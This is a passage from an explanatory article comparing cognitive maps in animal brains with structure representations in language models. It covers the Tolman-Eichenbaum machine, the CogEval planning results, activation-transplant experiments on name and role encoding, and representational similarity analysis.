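Samborska and colleagues also recorded from two areas of the mouse brain. In the prefrontal cortex, near the front, many cells kept the same role in every layout. One fired whenever the mouse started a trial, wherever the starting port was. In the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, cell activity depended more on the details of each layout. Some cells responded to a particular port regardless of its role, and others changed what they responded to when the layout changed. Brain imaging in *Entorhinal and ventromedial prefrontal cortices abstract and generalize the structure* (Baram, Muller and colleagues, 2021) suggests that people have a similar ability.

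The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine is an influential proposal for how brains might do this. It is a neural network that Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, built to predict what comes next as it moves through many environments with the same structure but different contents. It keeps three things apart:

- *g* is the current position in the structure, without any information about what is there.
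- *x* is what the network senses at that position.
- *p* combines the two and serves as a memory of what was where.

In simplified form, the calculation is

$$g_{t+1} = f(W_{a_t}\, g_t), \qquad p_t = g_t \otimes x_t$$

where $a_t$ is the action at time *t*, $W_{a_t}$ the learned effect of that action on position, and ⊗ stands for forming every product of an element of *g* with an element of *x*. The first part is path integration, extended from physical space to any structure with regular relations. To predict what it will sense after a move, the network updates *g* and looks up the memory that contains the new position.

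In a family tree, for instance, the actions are relations such as "brother" or "daughter". Given that Bob is the brother of Cat, who is Fran's mother, a trained network correctly predicted that Bob's niece is Fran. It had never been shown that connection, but it had learned from other families how the relations combine. Knowing the structure also reduces the exploration needed. In one grid example, 18 steps are enough to infer all 42 connections between neighbouring places.

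For this to work, *g* must be the same whenever the network returns to a position and different for different positions. "Uncle", for example, must change *g* in the same way as "father" followed by "brother". This is the same requirement as coherence in the taxi tests. The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine learned to meet it through prediction, which is also how language models learn. Its designers built in the separation of *g* from *p*, whereas a language model would have to learn any such separation.

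When an animal enters a new environment, its place cells (hippocampal cells that respond to location) change where they fire, apparently at random. The network's memory cells also changed where they fired, but in a way that preserved some of the structure. The proposal therefore predicted that place cells in real brains would preserve it too, and Whittington and colleagues found signs of this in recordings from animals.

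This explanation is probably incomplete, though. If the frontal cortex worked the same way, El-Gaby and colleagues might have found cells that always stood for, say, the third stage of the loop. But only 24% of the cells tuned to a stage stayed tuned to it in a new task, about the 25% expected by chance. Most frontal cells tracked how close the mouse was to its next reward. Some of these also fired at a fixed point in the loop after the mouse had taken a particular step, such as visiting a certain location. A series of such cells can maintain the memory of a step through the loop until that step is due again. This stores a new sequence directly in the cells' activity, without attaching new contents to a separate representation of the structure.

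### Map tasks for language models

Momennejad studies how people plan, and with other researchers at Microsoft she turned experiments of this kind into written questions. In Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, one question describes six rooms. From the lobby, room 1 leads to room 3 and then room 5, which contains $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then room 6, which contains $50. The best first choice is room 2. The researchers then changed one thing:

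- If room 5 turns out to contain $100, the best choice becomes room 1.
- If room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 4 to room 5, the best choice also becomes room 1.
- If a new room leads from the lobby straight to room 6, the model should take the shortcut.
- If a door on the best route is blocked, it has to find a detour.

The first change is a descendant of latent learning, because the layout stays the same while the reward changes.

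The study's main strength was its controls. The researchers used six layouts, including lines, trees and clusters of densely connected rooms. They replaced the rooms with people or objects to see whether the subject mattered, and tried three settings for how random a model's answers were. They asked the three OpenAI models each question 30 times at each setting. The original human experiments had used pictures or videos, so the written versions were unlikely to be in the training data. These are some of the average scores, where 1 is best:

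| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of one step | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Path of two steps | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Path of three steps | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Changed reward | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Changed connections | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Detour | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Shortcut | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Shortcut, with a prompt to reason in steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

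Accuracy depended on the layout, the subject and the task, but not on the randomness setting. The number of rooms did not explain the difficulty, because the models did worse on a tree with seven rooms than on two parallel lines with 12. They also did badly on layouts with dense clusters. At the least random setting, GPT-4 failed all 30 attempts to find the shortest path to a room in a neighbouring cluster in one of these layouts.

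The models' mistakes were inventing connections between rooms, taking unnecessarily long paths and going round in circles. More than 20% of GPT-4's four-step plans contained an invented connection. But the models did well when asked to list which rooms were connected.

Momennejad and colleagues suggest that the models do not understand the structure behind the problems and succeed mainly when the prompt gives the whole route. The falling scores suggest more than occasional errors, because if GPT-4 had made each step correctly 99% of the time, it would have completed three steps about 97% of the time rather than 55%. But longer paths also require choosing between branches, and searching several branches is hard without writing anything down. Prompting GPT-4 to write out its steps raised its score on ordinary shortcuts from 0.56 to 1.00. This prompting didn't help with shortcuts by teleportation,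 and GPT-4 struggled with longer unfamiliar paths even when told to search systematically.

The study also can't show that people would do better, because nobody gave them the same written questions. In the original experiments, people saw one place at a time and took the test only after they had shown signs of learning the layout. Momennejad and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they did not aim to compare the models with people.

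*How language models extrapolate outside the training data* (2024) reports that models trained to reason with a cognitive map could plan paths on text-described grids larger than those they had trained on, while models using an ordinary chain of thought could not. None of the general models tested could learn the method from a few examples in the prompt. The researchers speculated that o1 might do better but had no evidence.

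No one appears to have published results from repeating CogEval with reasoning models from 2025 or 2026. These models would probably solve the six-room problems easily, since they can write out the connections and check each branch. That would show that they can plan with a written map, as GPT-6 Astra did in unfamiliar games, but it would not show what they represent internally.

### Names and roles inside language models

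In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) examined the internals of 11 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families. They tested the models on short descriptions of three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". The larger models could usually work out relations that the text did not state, such as who Carol's grandmother was. They did this just as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

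To find out how the models stored these relations, Qin and colleagues combined activations from different prompts:

1. They recorded a model's activations as it read about Alice, Beth and Carol.
2. They recorded them again for Daisy, her daughter Eve and Eve's daughter Fiona.
3. In the first recording, they replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve".
4. They asked the model about Eve's family.

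After the transplant, the model answered as if Eve's mother were Alice and her daughter Carol. So the transplant had put Eve's name into Beth's role and left the rest of the family unchanged. If the model had attached the fact "has mother Daisy" to Eve, it would still have named Daisy as her mother.

The two parts also combine in a simple way. The activations **a** for a name *n* in a role *s* are approximately

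$$\mathbf{a}(n,s) \approx \phi_{\text{name}}(n) + \phi_{\text{role}}(s)$$

The difference between two roles should therefore be the same for every name. When Qin and colleagues measured this difference with one name and applied it to two other names, the models mostly behaved as if those two people had swapped roles.

This is the best evidence so far that representations in language models resemble the maps proposed to exist in animal brains. Like the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine, these models represent structure separately from the things that fill it, but they learned to do so without a design that required it. The evidence comes from both probing and editing the activations.

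The resemblance has limits. The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine updates its position after every step, so each position reflects the whole path. Qin and colleagues tested whether language models do the same. In one prompt, Beth was Alice's mother, so "Beth has daughter Carol" made Carol Alice's sister. They took the activations for that statement and put them into a prompt where Beth was Alice's daughter. The models mostly still treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter rather than her sister. They had apparently stored each relation separately and combined the two only when a question required it, although the earlier path influenced some results, especially for family trees.

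This way of storing relations could help explain GPT-4's results on CogEval. A model that stores connections separately can recite them easily, but it has to combine them when asked about a path, and each extra step takes more work. This explanation is speculative, because Qin and colleagues studied models other than GPT-4 and used problems with only two connections.

Because the relations are stored separately, they can also contradict each other. The researchers edited one small set of activations and made a model name Beth as Alice's daughter but Daisy as Beth's mother. This inconsistency was artificial, but it fits the kind of graph-like memory that Warren and colleagues proposed for people.

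The experiments changed names but kept familiar relations, such as mother and daughter. They show that the models separate surface form from familiar structures. They don't test whether the models represent structures as cleanly when those structures were rare or absent in the training data.

### Measuring similarity between models and brains

Researchers who compare models with brains more directly often use representational similarity analysis. They can't match individual cells to individual numbers in a network, so they compare which things each system treats as similar. They record the brain's response to each of a set of stimuli, and calculate how different the responses to each pair are:

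$$D_{ij} = 1 - \text{corr}(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{x}_j)$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the pattern of activity for stimulus *i*. They do the same for the network and then calculate the correlation between the two sets of differences. Suppose that the brain's differences are 0.2 for cat and dog, 0.9 for cat and car, and 0.8 for dog and car, while the network's are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6. The correlation is over 0.99, because both systems treat the animals as similar and the car as different, even though they may encode them in completely different ways.

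Some researchers see results of this kind as signs of convergence. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that as networks grow, their representations move towards a shared statistical model of reality. The idea is plausible, since brains and networks both learn to predict a world with the same regularities. Qin and colleagues suggest more specifically that brains and language models arrived at similar principles because both must reuse structure and quickly attach new contents to it. Critics such as the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers reply that a network can match brain data using features that have little to do with how people perceive or think. For example, animals and vehicles differ in outline, texture and typical background, so a network that responded only to the background might still group them as a brain does.

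Two systems whose representations match perfectly on familiar stimuli may still behave differently on unfamiliar ones. For example, one decoder might count back through the alphabet while another uses a memorised rot-13 table, with both storing each decoded letter in the same format. Their stored representations of rot-13 messages are identical, so representational similarity analysis on those messages correctly gives a perfect score. But on a rot-12 message, only the first decoder produces the right letters, because the second still uses its rot-13 table.

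Samborska and colleagues recorded cells in the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus of mice. Within a single layout, cells in both areas represented the mouse's choice and whether it received a reward, though to different degrees. The areas differed most clearly when the layout changed, because prefrontal cells tended to keep their roles while hippocampal cells often changed theirs. The researchers saw this because they compared patterns of activity across layouts as well as within them. A comparison between people and language models would need the same design, with both solving common and rare versions of a problem while researchers record how their representations change.
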